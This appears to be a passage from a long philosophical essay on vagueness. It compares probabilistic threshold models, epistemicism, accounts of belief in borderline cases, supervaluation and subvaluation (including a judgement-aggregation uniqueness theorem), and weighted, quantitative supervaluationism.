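Cox showed that, under some technical conditions, any measure like this can be rescaled to obey the two basic laws of probability, p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A) and p(A) + p(not A) = 1. The conditions do exclude some cases, since the theorem can fail if there are only finitely many statements, but few people reject the conclusion for that reason.

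The fourth assumption matters most for vague words. All contradictions are equivalent in classical logic, so "the room is warm and not warm" must be exactly as plausible as "7 is prime and not prime". A fuzzy logician who uses the minimum rule gives the first a degree of 0.5 if the room is a borderline case, and the second a degree of 0. He accepts that Cox's proof is valid but rejects this assumption. Formulas that are equivalent in classical logic need not be equivalent in a many-valued logic, and Hájek and colleagues attribute well-known misunderstandings of fuzzy logic to neglect of this point.

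The theorem is therefore a good reason to use probabilities for sentences that are true or false, but it gives no reason to think that vague sentences are like that. Accepting the theorem is also compatible with using fuzzy logic. Hájek and colleagues combined probability with fuzzy logic by treating "it will rain" as an ordinary true-or-false sentence and "rain is probable" as a vague sentence whose degree of truth equals the probability of rain. They wrote axioms for such vague sentences in Łukasiewicz logic and proved that an assignment of degrees satisfies the axioms exactly when it comes from probabilities.

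### What there is to be uncertain about

A probability has to be the probability of something, and in the threshold model it is the probability that "comfortably warm" starts to apply at or below a certain temperature. One may ask what could make the term start at one temperature instead of another.

Epistemicists answer that the way a community uses a word gives it an exact boundary. Timothy Williamson, the best known of them, also explains why nobody can find out where it is. Suppose the boundary of "tall" is at 180 cm, and a woman correctly judges that a man of 180.1 cm is tall. If people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary might have been at 180.2 cm. Nobody would have noticed the difference, so she would have made the same judgement and been wrong. Williamson holds that knowledge requires a margin for error, which her judgement lacks, so she does not know that the man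 is tall. Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, sums up vagueness on this view as "irremediable ignorance".

Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* sets out a short argument for epistemicism. Joe's finances make him a borderline case of "rich". Either Joe is rich or he isn't. If he is, it is a fact that he is rich, and if he isn't, it is a fact that he isn't. So there is a fact about whether Joe is rich, and since we can know everything about his finances without discovering it, the fact must be hidden from us.

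Field accepts the first step but denies the second. He thinks "it is a determinate fact that Joe is rich" says more than "Joe is rich", so Joe can be rich or not rich without there being a determinate fact about which. He calls the epistemicist's conclusion "beyond belief" because it treats two very different kinds of unanswerable question as the same. Physics may imply that nobody can learn certain details of the inside of a black hole, even though those details exist. It is hard to believe that whether Joe is rich is a detail of that sort, which a being with better faculties could discover.

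An epistemicist can point out that incredulity isn't a proof, and that Field has to rely on the word "determinately", which he admits he can't define in simpler terms. But Field's black hole example does show that epistemicists must say there really is a line, not merely that it is convenient to reason as if there were one.

The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. Schiffer imagines two judges with a case that the law doesn't determinately settle, even after exhaustive study. One thinks the legal question has no true answer, and the other thinks it has one that nobody can know. It would be irrational for the second judge to keep looking for an answer she believes nobody can find. Both have to decide the case on other grounds, like the judge with the borderline drunk driver.

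#### Lines that differ between speakers

The probabilities do not require a hidden line that everyone shares. *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern, 2018) proposes a logic in which a state of the world has an objective part, such as the number of grains of sugar in a cup of coffee, and a subjective part for each person. The subjective part includes how sweet the coffee tastes to her and where she currently draws the line for "sweet". Each person counts "the coffee is sweet" as simply true or false, but people may disagree, and the same person may change her mind after three sugary cups.

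The degree of truth of "the coffee is sweet" is then the share of people who count it as true. Because people's states vary from one occasion to another, Halpern averages this share over the possible combinations of states, weighted by their probability, which makes the degree of truth an expected truth value. Suppose 80 out of 100 tasters would count the coffee as sweet if they had drunk nothing else, and 60 would do so after a sweet breakfast. If both situations are equally likely, the sentence is true to degree 0.7. "The coffee is not sweet" gets 0.3, as in fuzzy logic. But the shares for "sweet" and "strong" don't determine the share for both together, as with the guests' votes on warmth and power use.

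Halpern has an unusual explanation of the sorites paradox. Suppose someone removes grains from a heap of sand one by one and asks a woman each time whether it is still a heap. If she keeps answering, she will eventually say no, though she might do so at a different grain on another day. So removing a grain does sometimes change her answer. People still accept the principle that it never does because they imagine being asked for the first time and then once more, one grain later. Hardly anyone who had just decided that it was a heap would change her mind over a single grain. This claim about people is plausible and testable.

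Halpern can also reproduce much of Williamson's account. Suppose a woman counts men as tall from 180 cm and can estimate heights to within 2 cm. She calls a man tall only if her estimate is at least 182 cm, because otherwise he might be under 180 cm. Her estimate is sure to be that high only if he is at least 184 cm. A man of 183 cm is therefore tall by her standard, but she may not say so. Halpern regards this gap between being true and being reliably reported as a hallmark of vagueness. Williamson describes it as the difference between being tall and being clearly tall. They disagree over whether, if one of two men with identical measurements is thin, the other must be too. Williamson thinks so, while Halpern thinks it depends on who is judging and when.

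This makes the probabilities about what people would say. It also answers the complaint about artificial precision, because a share of speakers can be understood in the same way as an opinion poll result. The drawback is that it assumes each person, in each state, has an answer ready for every case. Halpern notes that people could be allowed to reply "I'm not prepared to say", but then it is unclear at which grain a person would first say that.

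### Meanings that nobody has settled

Speakers often have no ready answer when asked exactly what they meant. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. Does this include a future in which genetic engineering has made our descendants a different species? What if everyone has been uploaded and exists only as a computer program, or everyone is frozen and awaiting revival? The friend hadn't thought about any of these cases. If asked, he might say that he obviously meant to include one, have no idea about another, and give an answer about the third that depends on how the question is worded. It seems that even a complete description of his brain when he spoke wouldn't settle what he meant.

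A Bayesian, who thinks ideal reasoning means assigning probabilities to claims and updating them on evidence, can accept all of this and still use probabilities. In her model of the world, she represents the meaning of the friend's sentence with a latent variable, a quantity nobody observes directly. His words, tone and later explanations are evidence about that meaning. The mathematics allows her to remain uncertain about it even if her evidence includes every physical fact.

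The temperature of a gas is such a variable. In a standard model, each component of each particle's velocity comes from a bell curve whose variance is proportional to the temperature. Someone who knows every velocity exactly can estimate the temperature from their spread, but not with certainty, because a slightly higher or lower temperature could have produced the same velocities. With *N* particles, the relative error is about √(2/(3*N*)), which is 8% for 100 particles and a few parts in a trillion for a litre of gas. Nothing else in the model would remove this uncertainty, but temperature is still a useful quantity.

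The example proves that a probability can remain even when all the physical facts are known. It is less clear what that probability is about, since the Bayesian agrees that nothing could ever resolve it. We normally judge degrees of belief by whether the claims turn out true. One common rule penalises a person with confidence *c* in a claim by (1 − *c*)² if the claim turns out true and by *c*² if it turns out false. This rule can't be applied if nothing will ever settle whether the claim is true. The Bayesian can reply that the variable is useful because it helps predict other things, such as what the friend will say if asked about uploads. But those predictions would be the same if we said that his meaning was partly unsettled. Besides, the remaining uncertainty about the gas is too small to need interpreting, while whether the friend was right could depend on the remaining uncertainty about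 "extinct".

#### Approximation, context and nonsense

Vagueness is only one motive for replacing "true" and "false" with degrees. Another is approximation, since "the shop is 500 metres away" seems nearly true if the distance is 503 metres. A third is that the meanings of words shift with context. If someone asks whether there is any water in the fridge, the answer "yes, in the cells of the aubergine" is true in one sense but useless in the intended one. Finally, some sentences, such as "colourless green ideas sleep furiously", seem too meaningless to be either true or false.

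Probabilities over meanings handle the middle two cases fairly well. If the speaker may have meant "to within 1 metre", "to within 10" or "to within 50", with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, then the claim about the shop is true with probability 0.9 when the distance is 503 metres. The listener also learns how large an error the speaker would tolerate, in metres, which a degree of truth alone would leave out. Context works the same way, since the answer about the fridge depends on which meaning the questioner had in mind. Nonsense fits neither approach. The negation of "There is a tiger in my house" is true, but "colourless green ideas don't sleep furiously" is as meaningless as the sentence it negates, so giving both original sentences a low number would hide the difference between falsehood and nonsense.

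A more ambitious argument for degrees of truth concerns whole models of the world, not single sentences. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, and so is Aristotle's physics, but Newton's is much closer to the truth. Someone who gives probabilities only to the claim that a theory is exactly true has to put both near 0. This is a good reason to want some measure of closeness to the truth, but it doesn't show how to construct one, and the fuzzy rules for "and" and "or" are little help. A Bayesian can also capture part of the difference by asking how probable it is that each theory predicts, say, planetary positions to within a certain error.

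The shape of the Earth seems to be a harder case, because it appears to show that vagueness doesn't obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 0.8 confident that the Earth is a sphere, because "sphere" is a little vague, and certain that every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre. The laws of probability then require her to be at least 0.8 confident that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre. But that is plainly false, since the radius is about 21 km greater at the equator than at the poles.

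I think the argument fails, but it shows an easy mistake to make. Suppose "sphere" has a loose meaning with probability 0.8 and a strict one with probability 0.2. On the loose meaning, the Earth is a sphere, but the points on a sphere's surface need not be equally far from its centre. On the strict meaning, they must be, but the Earth is not a sphere. Neither meaning makes both premises true, so the conclusion gets probability 0. The mistake is to be certain of the geometrical premise while using "sphere" in its everyday sense. Anyone who assigns probabilities to meanings has to keep one meaning throughout each argument, and can't treat even textbook definitions as certain when the words in them are in ordinary use.

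### What to believe when all the facts are in

Suppose a collector has examined two coins and knows everything relevant about them. One is borderline "shiny", the other is borderline "old", and the two matters are unrelated. She is 0.5 confident that the first is shiny and 0.5 confident that the second is old. How confident should she be that the first is shiny and the second is old?

If her confidence obeys the laws of probability, the answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, just as for two tosses of a fair coin. MacFarlane objects in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* that it doesn't seem irrational to half-believe the whole claim. The problem is clearer with longer claims. If Harry is borderline bald, borderline thin and borderline nice, a probabilist should be only 0.125 confident that he is all three, and with ten such qualities, only about 0.001 confident that he has them all. Epistemicists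 have to accept this because they think that whether Harry has each quality is a separate hidden fact.

Smith gets 0.5, because he thinks confidence should match expected degree of truth. Keefe (2016) explains in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* that this gives ordinary probabilities when no word is vague, since every degree of truth is then 0 or 1. When every fact is known, only one possibility is left, so confidence equals the degree of truth. The collector should therefore use the minimum rule.

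Stephen Schiffer also gets 0.5, but from a second kind of partial belief. According to Schiffer, a person who wonders how a coin landed is uncertain, while a person looking at a borderline shiny coin is ambivalent, and only uncertainty has to obey the laws of probability. A person can be in both states at once, so Schiffer requires that the uncertain and ambivalent parts of their belief in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. MacFarlane likes the distinction but shows that Schiffer's rules are inconsistent. In one example, a man is unsure how much hair Frank has and how tall Mary is. The rules give the four parts of his belief in "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" and in its negation as 0.06, 0.44, 0.26 and 0.21, which add up to 0.97 instead of 1.

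Field's answer is 0, rather than 0.5 or 0.25. He holds that confidence in a claim should equal the probability that it is *determinately* true. Suppose we think there is a 0.3 chance that Sam is determinately rich, a 0.2 chance that he is determinately not rich, and a 0.5 chance that he is a borderline case. Then we should be 0.3 confident that he is rich and 0.2 confident that he isn't. The remaining 0.5 measures how far we regard the question as having no answer. We should still be fully confident that Sam is rich or not rich, because that is determinately true in every case. The collector is certain that both coins are borderline, so he should have no confidence that the first is shiny, none that it isn't, and none in the claim about both coins.

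| Account | "The first coin is shiny" | "…and the second is old" | "The first is shiny or not shiny" | "The first is shiny and not shiny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Smith's expected truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Schiffer's ambivalence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Field's determinate truth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each rival to probability gives up a different assumption of Cox's theorem. Schiffer represents belief with more than one number, Field lets confidence in "not A" vary independently of confidence in A, and Smith treats some classically equivalent sentences differently.

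The intuition in favour of 0.5 is weaker than it looks. By the same reasoning, the collector should half-believe that the first coin is shiny and the second isn't old, that the first isn't shiny and the second is old, and that neither description fits. These three claims and the original claim that both descriptions fit exclude one another, yet her confidence in the four adds up to 2. A probabilist can explain why 0.5 is tempting. If the main question is how strict to be with words in general, a lenient person will accept both descriptions and a strict person will accept neither, so the probability that both apply is 0.5. But the probability that only one applies is then 0.

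Smith and Schiffer face a further problem with related claims. MacFarlane adapts an example in which Tek is taller than Tim, both are borderline tall, and we are 0.5 confident that Tek is tall and 0.4 confident that Tim is. Under the minimum rule, we should be 0.4 confident that both are tall, and also 0.4 confident that Tim is tall and Tek isn't, even though Tek is taller. On a threshold model, our confidence that Tim is tall and Tek isn't should be 0.

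Field avoids these results, but his account treats all borderline cases alike. Someone who is certain that rooms at 17 °C and 19 °C are both borderline has no confidence that either is comfortably warm, though she would surely pick the second if asked for a comfortably warm room. Field could say that she relies on her belief that the second room is warmer, which isn't vague. Keefe says much the same about a coach who wants a tall basketball player and chooses the taller of two borderline candidates. The coach's beliefs about who is taller explain the choice, without any degree of belief that either man is tall.

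Keefe doubts that a single number could represent a person's attitude to a borderline claim. Bob and Cam can both know Tek's exact height and still differ in how inclined they are to call him tall, whereas on Smith's account they must be equally confident. Smith might reply that he is describing how confident they ought to be. But Smith also thinks it irrational to place an ordinary bet on a borderline claim, because nothing will settle who has won, while a bet on a coin toss at the same degree of confidence may be sensible. Anyone who uses the number to guide action must therefore know how much of it comes from vagueness. People also don't always want a thing more when it fits a word better. Someone who wants coffee may not want a drink halfway between coffee and tea at all. Keefe concludes that there may be no uniform rule for belief in borderline cases. People asked whether Tek is tall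 sometimes half-believe it, sometimes decline to answer, and often just say that he is tallish.

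## Supervaluation: true on every acceptable way of making a word precise

The threshold model gives "comfortably warm" one boundary in an unknown place. Supervaluation starts from the same range of possible boundaries but treats none of them as the real one. People have never decided exactly where between 16 °C and 20 °C a room becomes comfortably warm, and any line in that range would fit the way they already talk. On this view, a sentence is true if it would be true wherever they drew the line. This keeps the laws of classical logic without assuming a hidden boundary, which is largely why philosophers often treat supervaluation as the standard theory of vagueness.

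### From empty names to vague words

Supervaluation was first applied to names that refer to nothing, rather than to vague words, in van Fraassen's (1966) *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*. "Pegasus has a white tail" arguably has no truth value, because Pegasus does not exist. Yet "Pegasus has a white tail or does not have one" looks like a law of logic. Van Fraassen considered every way of marking the simple sentences true or false. Each way makes one half of the "or" sentence true, so the whole sentence is true on all of them, even though neither half is true on all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic*, logicians developed supervaluations to strengthen "neutral" logics, which withhold truth values from simple sentences with empty names.

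Henry Mehlberg had already proposed something similar for vague words in 1958, but the classic account is the philosopher Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), which describes vagueness as a "deficiency of meaning". The meaning of "comfortably warm" settles the clear cases and leaves the rest open, and a precisification fills in what is missing. It can't change the clear cases, so it can't exclude a room at 20 °C or include one at 16 °C. It must also preserve relations between cases, so if it counts a room as comfortably warm, it must count any slightly warmer room too.

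A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every acceptable precisification, and superfalse if it is false on every one. Supervaluationists equate truth with supertruth and falsity with superfalsity, so a sentence that is true on some precisifications and false on others is neither true nor false. It falls into a truth-value gap. Suppose "comfortably warm" has only three precisifications, with cutoffs at 17, 18 and 19 °C. The living room is at 18.5 °C and the bedroom is at 17.5 °C.

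| Sentence | Line at 17 °C | Line at 18 °C | Line at 19 °C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The living room is comfortably warm | True | True | False | Neither |
| The living room is not comfortably warm | False | False | True | Neither |
| The living room is comfortably warm or it is not | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| The living room is comfortably warm and it is not | False | False | False | Superfalse |
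| The bedroom is comfortably warm | True | False | False | Neither |
| If the bedroom is comfortably warm, so is the living room | True | True | True | Supertrue |

The third sentence is supertrue because each line puts the living room on one side or the other, though not always on the same side. Every law of classical logic is also supertrue, because each precisification is an ordinary two-valued interpretation on which those laws hold. The last sentence in the table is a penumbral connection, a logical relation between borderline cases.

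Fine also argued that anyone who accepts four modest requirements has to define truth in this way. Complete precisifications must follow classical logic. A sentence that is already true or false must stay so as its words become more precise. It must be possible to complete any partial precisification. Finally, if a sentence has no truth value, one way of making it more precise must make it true and another must make it false. The argument depends most on this last requirement. It implies that a sentence that would come out true however people completed its meaning already has a truth value, because nothing could make it false.

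Critics have doubted that anyone could grasp a complete precisification of a whole language. Fine replied that we can understand what a precise shade of red is without being able to specify one. Jerry Fodor and Ernie LePore objected more deeply that nobody can learn about a vague language by studying precise ones. Having borderline cases is part of what "small" means, for example, and a precise substitute has none. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, answers on Fine's behalf that the ways people could sharpen a word are already part of what it means. This answer seems right for "comfortably warm", where the competing cutoffs are easy to describe, but it is less convincing for "harmful", because it is unclear what a complete list of precise substitutes would look like.

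### Some step is the last, but no particular step is

Suppose the living room cools from 20 °C to 16 °C in 100 equal steps, and the acceptable lines are at 16.04 °C, 16.08 °C and so on up to 20 °C. On each line, exactly one step takes the room from comfortably warm to not comfortably warm. So "some step makes the difference" is supertrue, and the second premise of the sorites, that no step does, is superfalse. But "the fortieth step makes the difference" is true on one line and false on the other 99, so it is neither true nor false, and the same goes for every other step.

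Fine gives two reasons why the premise nevertheless seems true. First, the exact point of change looks arbitrary, but this can happen without vagueness. For example, some straw breaks the camel's back, though it would be strange to pick one out in advance. Second, which step refutes the premise depends on the precisification, so nobody who examines the steps individually will find it.

Many people still find it hard to accept that "some step is the last" can be true when it isn't true of any particular step. Varzi mentions what Jamie Tappenden called the objection from upper-case letters, in which the critic insists that if "A or B" is true then EITHER A OR B must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a worry about whether supervaluationists are being honest when they say that a person stops being a child on some particular day but add, when pressed, that childhood has no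 sharp threshold. This can look like Peter Unger's nihilism, under which people could also go on talking about children because it is useful.

Fine thinks that the table-banger has equivocated. Suppose John has gone fishing, and someone says "John went to the bank". The sentence is true if "bank" means a river bank and false if it means a place that keeps money. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings, so we can accept it without knowing which one the speaker had in mind. An "or" sentence needs a true half if "true" means true on one given reading, but not if it means true on all readings. The analogy is imperfect because logicians normally want a speaker to settle an ambiguity before they apply logic, and because speakers can switch between the meanings of "bank" halfway through a sentence, which they can't do with the possible boundaries of "warm". The bank example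 shows that the supervaluationist's use of "or" is coherent, but not that truth on all readings is what we ordinarily mean by truth.

Rosanna Keefe, who defends supervaluation in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), blames the discomfort on a confusion between two claims. The first is that, definitely, some step is the last comfortably warm one, and the second is that some step is definitely the last. Only the second would give the word a sharp boundary, and supervaluationists reject it. On Keefe's view, people are right that "warm" has no sharp boundary, but wrong to think this refutes the first claim. She also holds that philosophers should compare theories of vagueness as packages, since every solution to the sorites has some consequence that sounds wrong. That is a fair point against epistemicists, whose hidden last step is at least as hard to believe. But people tend to reject "some step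 is the last" even without the word "definitely", and Keefe has to tell them that they have misunderstood a simple sentence of their own language.

### What "definitely" does to the rules of proof

We can express Keefe's distinction within the language by using the word "definitely". "Definitely A" is true if A is true on every acceptable precisification, and false otherwise. A borderline case of "warm" is then something that is neither definitely warm nor definitely not warm. In the example with three lines, "the living room is definitely comfortably warm" is false, because the line at 19 °C excludes the room.

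Fine claimed that his theory makes "a difference to truth, but not to logic". This holds for a language without "definitely", but several familiar rules of proof fail once the word is added. On the usual definition, an argument is valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever its premises are. "The room is definitely warm" then follows from "the room is warm", because anything supertrue is definitely true. Varzi discusses four rules, collected by Timothy Williamson, that produce invalid arguments when applied to this valid one.

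| Classical rule | What goes into it | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional proof: if B follows from A, "if A then B" is a law | "Definitely warm" follows from "warm" | If a room is warm, it is definitely warm |
| Contraposition: if B follows from A, "not A" follows from "not B" | The same | Any room that is not definitely warm is not warm |
| Indirect proof: if A leads to a contradiction, "not A" is a law | "Warm but not definitely warm" leads to a contradiction | No room is warm without being definitely warm |
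| Proof by cases: if C follows from A and from B, it follows from "A or B" | "Definitely warm or definitely not warm" follows from "warm" and from "not warm" | Every room is definitely warm or definitely not warm |

The living room at 18.5 °C is a counterexample to the first three conclusions. If the line for "warm" is drawn at 17 °C or 18 °C, the room is warm but not definitely warm. If the fourth conclusion were true, there would be no borderline cases.

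The word "true" causes similar problems. Alfred Tarski expected any theory of truth to imply every sentence like "'the room is warm' is true if and only if the room is warm". Together with "the room is warm or it is not", such sentences would make either "the room is warm" or "the room is not warm" true and leave no truth-value gap. A supervaluationist therefore has to treat "true" like "definitely". Each side of Tarski's sentence then follows from the other, but the "if and only if" sentence isn't supertrue.

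According to Varzi, Keefe's remedy is to add "definitely" to the rules. If B follows from A, one may conclude "if definitely A, then B". In the first case, this gives only the harmless "if a room is definitely warm, it is definitely warm". The new rules are sound but weak. Brian Weatherson pointed out that if they replace the old ones, one can't prove even "if A then A". One could keep the old rules for arguments without "definitely" and use the new ones elsewhere, but this is clumsy and Varzi isn't sure it would work.

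Varzi prefers to change the definition of validity. He calls an argument valid if, on each precisification taken separately, true premises never lead to a false conclusion. The step from "warm" to "definitely warm" then fails, because when the line is drawn at 17 °C the living room is warm but not definitely warm. All four classical rules survive. Williamson and Keefe object that this definition does not use supertruth. Varzi answers that people often reason from borderline premises, for example when they say that if this man counts as short then so does his even shorter brother. This is a good answer, but the theory still identifies truth with supertruth while using a different property to decide which arguments are valid.

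### Lines around the acceptable lines

The 100 precisifications of the cooling room put a sharp boundary between temperatures that are definitely comfortably warm, such as 20 °C, and those that are not definitely so, such as 19.96 °C. This is the problem of higher-order vagueness again. The usual reply, which Keefe has developed in detail, is that "acceptable precisification" is itself vague. Some lines are clearly acceptable, others clearly aren't, and a line at 20.1 °C may be a borderline case.

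Delia Graff, improving on an argument by Crispin Wright, showed that this reply conflicts with the inference from "A" to "definitely A". In a series of three rooms, each slightly cooler than the one before, the first might be warm and the third not. If "warm" has no sharp boundary, a definitely warm room never comes just before one that is definitely not warm. If "definitely warm" has no sharp boundary either, a definitely definitely warm room never comes just before one that is definitely not definitely warm.

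1. The third room is not warm, so it is definitely not warm.
2. The second room is therefore not definitely warm, so it is definitely not definitely warm.
3. The first room is therefore not definitely definitely warm.
4. But the first room is warm, so it is definitely warm, and so it is definitely definitely warm.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. A longer series with realistically small differences needs one more "definitely" for each extra room. Varzi's definition of validity blocks the argument because it doesn't allow adding "definitely" to a premise. Someone who keeps the usual definition has to accept a sharp boundary at some level.

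In a later paper on vagueness, Fine gave up supervaluation, partly for this reason. Everyone wants to deny that there is a sharp line between the bald and the not bald, and the obvious way is to deny, for each neighbouring pair of men, that the first is bald and the second is not. A supervaluationist can't deny all of these claims, only refuse to assert them. Fine calls this position "extraordinary and quite counter-intuitive", and objects that it only moves the sharp line to "definitely bald" or "definitely definitely bald".

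His new theory treats vagueness as a feature of a whole series of cases. A row of stepping-stones can be uneven even though no single stone is, and in the same way "bald" can be indeterminate over a series of men without being indeterminate of any one of them. Fine therefore never denies "this man is bald or he is not" for any single man, but he does deny the long sentence that joins these claims with "and" for every man in the series. To make this consistent, he has to give up the inference from "A" and "not both A and B" to "not B". This is a serious loss, and Williamson has objected that the resulting logic rules out too many harmless arguments. The theory also does little to explain the case of the man who has lost one of his two heads, which doesn't belong to a series. Fine's change of mind is a reason to take higher-order vagueness seriously, but it doesn't weaken his earlier arguments.

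### Five conditions that single out supervaluation

If a sentence had to be true on only most precisifications, rather than all of them, two sentences could be true while their conjunction was false. Suppose the homeowner's instruction has three precisifications. On the first, the room is warm and power use is low. On the second, the room is warm but power use is not low. On the third, power use is low but the room is not warm. By majority vote, "the room is warm" and "power use is low" are both true, but "the room is warm and power use is low" is false.

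Committees that vote on logically connected questions have the same trouble, which social choice theorists study under the name "judgement aggregation". List, Egré and Dietrich applied methods from that field to vagueness in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (November 2026). They treat each precisification as a voter who gives every sentence a classical truth value, and ask which rules could combine these votes into an overall verdict. They proved that supervaluation is the only rule that satisfies their five conditions.

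| Condition | What it requires | Who would drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives an answer for every combination of classical verdicts | Someone who wants the majority to decide, in cases where the precisifications line up neatly |
| Consequence-closed truth | Whatever follows from overall truths is also an overall truth | Subvaluationists, and anyone who thinks truth on nearly all precisifications is enough |
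| Global unanimity preservation | If all precisifications agree about every sentence, their shared verdict stands | Hardly anyone |
| Sentence-wise independence | The verdict on a sentence depends only on how the precisifications judge that sentence | Defenders of truth-functional logics |
| Sensitivity | Every precisification could make a difference in some situation | Epistemicists |

The proof uses "winning coalitions", sets of precisifications whose agreement is enough to make a sentence true. Independence ensures that such sets exist, and closure under consequence makes them the same for every sentence. Suppose the precisifications that support A form one winning coalition and those that support B form another. Both sentences are then true, so "A and B" must also be true, but only the precisifications in both coalitions support it. Their overlap must therefore be a winning coalition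 too. Majority rule with three voters fails this test, because the first and second voters form a majority, as do the second and third, but their overlap is the second voter alone. If the overlaps always win and the number of precisifications is finite, there is a smallest winning coalition, and sensitivity requires it to include every precisification. The theorem also holds for infinitely many precisifications, which matters for a continuous scale such as temperature.

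Epistemicists can give up sensitivity. If every sentence must be overall true or false, and the number of precisifications is finite, the remaining conditions imply that a single precisification determines which sentences are overall true. For an epistemicist, this is the precisification that draws the line in the right place. Social choice theorists call such an arrangement a dictatorship, and the result is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting.

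Majority rule gives consistent verdicts if all the precisifications can be ordered along one scale. If the thresholds are 17, 18 and 19 °C, for example, the majority always agrees with the middle one. But this gives "comfortably warm" a sharp boundary at 18 °C, and List and colleagues see no reason to expect such an order when a sentence contains several vague words.

One might instead call a sentence true if it is true on some large share of precisifications, such as 99 in 100. The paper shows that the share needed for consistency depends on the size of the largest set of sentences that can't all be true together but would be consistent if any one were removed. If that set has *k* members, requiring a share above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. In the cooling room, the two end points and the 100 steps between them make up a set of 102 sentences, so only a share above 101/102 guarantees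 consistency. A threshold of 99 in 100 is too low because it counts all 102 sentences as true, even though they contradict one another.

Independence is the most question-begging condition. Anyone who thinks the truth value of "A or not A" should depend only on the values of "A" and "not A" will reject it. List and colleagues show how to recover one logic that works this way by applying the supervaluationist test only to simple sentences and then using a three-valued table for compounds. Fuzzy logicians would also reject independence, along with the assumption that everything starts from two-valued verdicts, so the theorem can't refute them. But it does show that the demand for unanimity isn't arbitrary, and that anyone who shares the supervaluationist's starting point but wants a different answer has to say which of the five conditions is wrong.

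### Subvaluation, the mirror image

Subvaluation counts a sentence as true if at least one precisification makes it true, and as false if at least one makes it false. A borderline sentence is then both true and false, which logicians call a truth-value glut. List and colleagues give the example of a nineteenth-century New York court case in which an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The defendant insisted that whales are mammals, but the court found for the inspector, on the everyday understanding that sea creatures are fish. If both uses of "fish" were acceptable, "whale oil is fish oil" would be neither true nor false under supervaluation, and both under subvaluation.

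The theorem has a mirror image, which keeps four of the conditions and replaces closure under consequence. The new condition is that if denying all the untrue sentences implies that another sentence is false, then that sentence isn't true either. Subvaluation is the only rule that satisfies these five conditions.

On this view, "the living room is warm" and "the living room is not warm" are both true, but "the living room is warm and not warm" is only false, because it is not true on any single line. So joining two truths with "and" doesn't always produce a truth. Modus ponens also fails, which is how subvaluationists escape the sorites. Just before the last step of the cooling series, the room is at 16.04 °C. It counts as warm on the lowest line, and the conditional "if it is warm now, it will still be warm after the next step" is true on all the other lines. Both premises are therefore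 true for the subvaluationist, but the conclusion is not, because a room at 16 °C isn't warm on any line.

Fine suggested in 1975 that the choice between gaps and gluts might be purely verbal, though he thought only gaps fit our practice of assertion. If someone asserts a sentence that is both true and false, the listener learns only that it isn't plainly false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no formal reason to prefer either theory, and experiments have found that borderline cases prompt people to say "both" as readily as "neither". These results are some evidence for subvaluation as an account of how people talk. But subvaluation doesn't let us infer "A and B" from "A" and "B" taken separately, so it would be awkward to use for much else.

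### Weighing the precisifications

Supervaluation puts a room at 19.9 °C and a room at 16.1 °C in the same gap, although the first is a much better example of "comfortably warm". In the 1970s, David Lewis and Hans Kamp suggested also measuring how many precisifications make a sentence true. *Quantitative supervaluationism* (Iacona and Iaquinto, 2025) develops this idea by giving each precisification a weight that reflects how acceptable it is, with weights that add up to 1. A sentence's degree of truth is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true, so supertrue sentences get 1 and superfalse sentences get 0.

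With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for the lines at 17, 18 and 19 °C, the simple sentences about the two rooms get degrees of 0.75 and 0.25. A fuzzy logician could assign them the same degrees, but would calculate the degrees of the compound sentences differently.

| Sentence | Weight of precisifications | Fuzzy degree (minimum and maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| The living room is comfortably warm | 0.75 | 0.75 |
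| The bedroom is comfortably warm | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The living room is comfortably warm or it is not | 1 | 0.75 |
| The living room is comfortably warm and it is not | 0 | 0.25 |
| The bedroom is comfortably warm and the living room is not | 0 | 0.25 |

The weights obey the laws of probability, so the degree of an "and" sentence depends on which precisifications make both its parts true. Iacona and Iaquinto illustrate this with Williamson's example of a man drifting off to sleep. At some moment, "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are equally true. The minimum rule then makes "he is awake and he is asleep" as true as either part. On their account it can have degree 0, because no acceptable precisification makes both parts true.

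They also give a graded test of validity, taken from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. An argument passes if its conclusion never falls short of 1 by more than its premises do in total. They prove that exactly the classically valid arguments pass. The sorites is one of them, but if the 100 lines have equal weight, the small shortfalls of its steps add up to 1, so its conclusion can be wholly false.

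The threshold model uses the same arithmetic, but in that model 0.75 is a person's confidence about where the real line lies. In supervaluation there is no real line, and 0.75 measures how much of the acceptable range makes the sentence true. The two numbers can differ if the person is mistaken about which lines are acceptable. Iacona and Iaquinto allow both readings, and think a number for how far it is reasonable to accept a sentence is useful even to philosophers who don't believe that truth comes in degrees.

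Williamson objected to an earlier version of the idea, on which "David is braver than Saul" means that "David is brave" is truer than "Saul is brave". If so, "Saul is brave, but David is braver" could never be true, since nothing is truer than a completely true sentence. Iacona and Iaquinto respond by keeping only one direction of the proposal. If "David is brave" is truer than "Saul is brave", then David is braver, but David can also be braver when both men are clearly brave. This answers the objection but gives up Lewis and Kamp's aim of using degrees of truth to explain what "braver" means.

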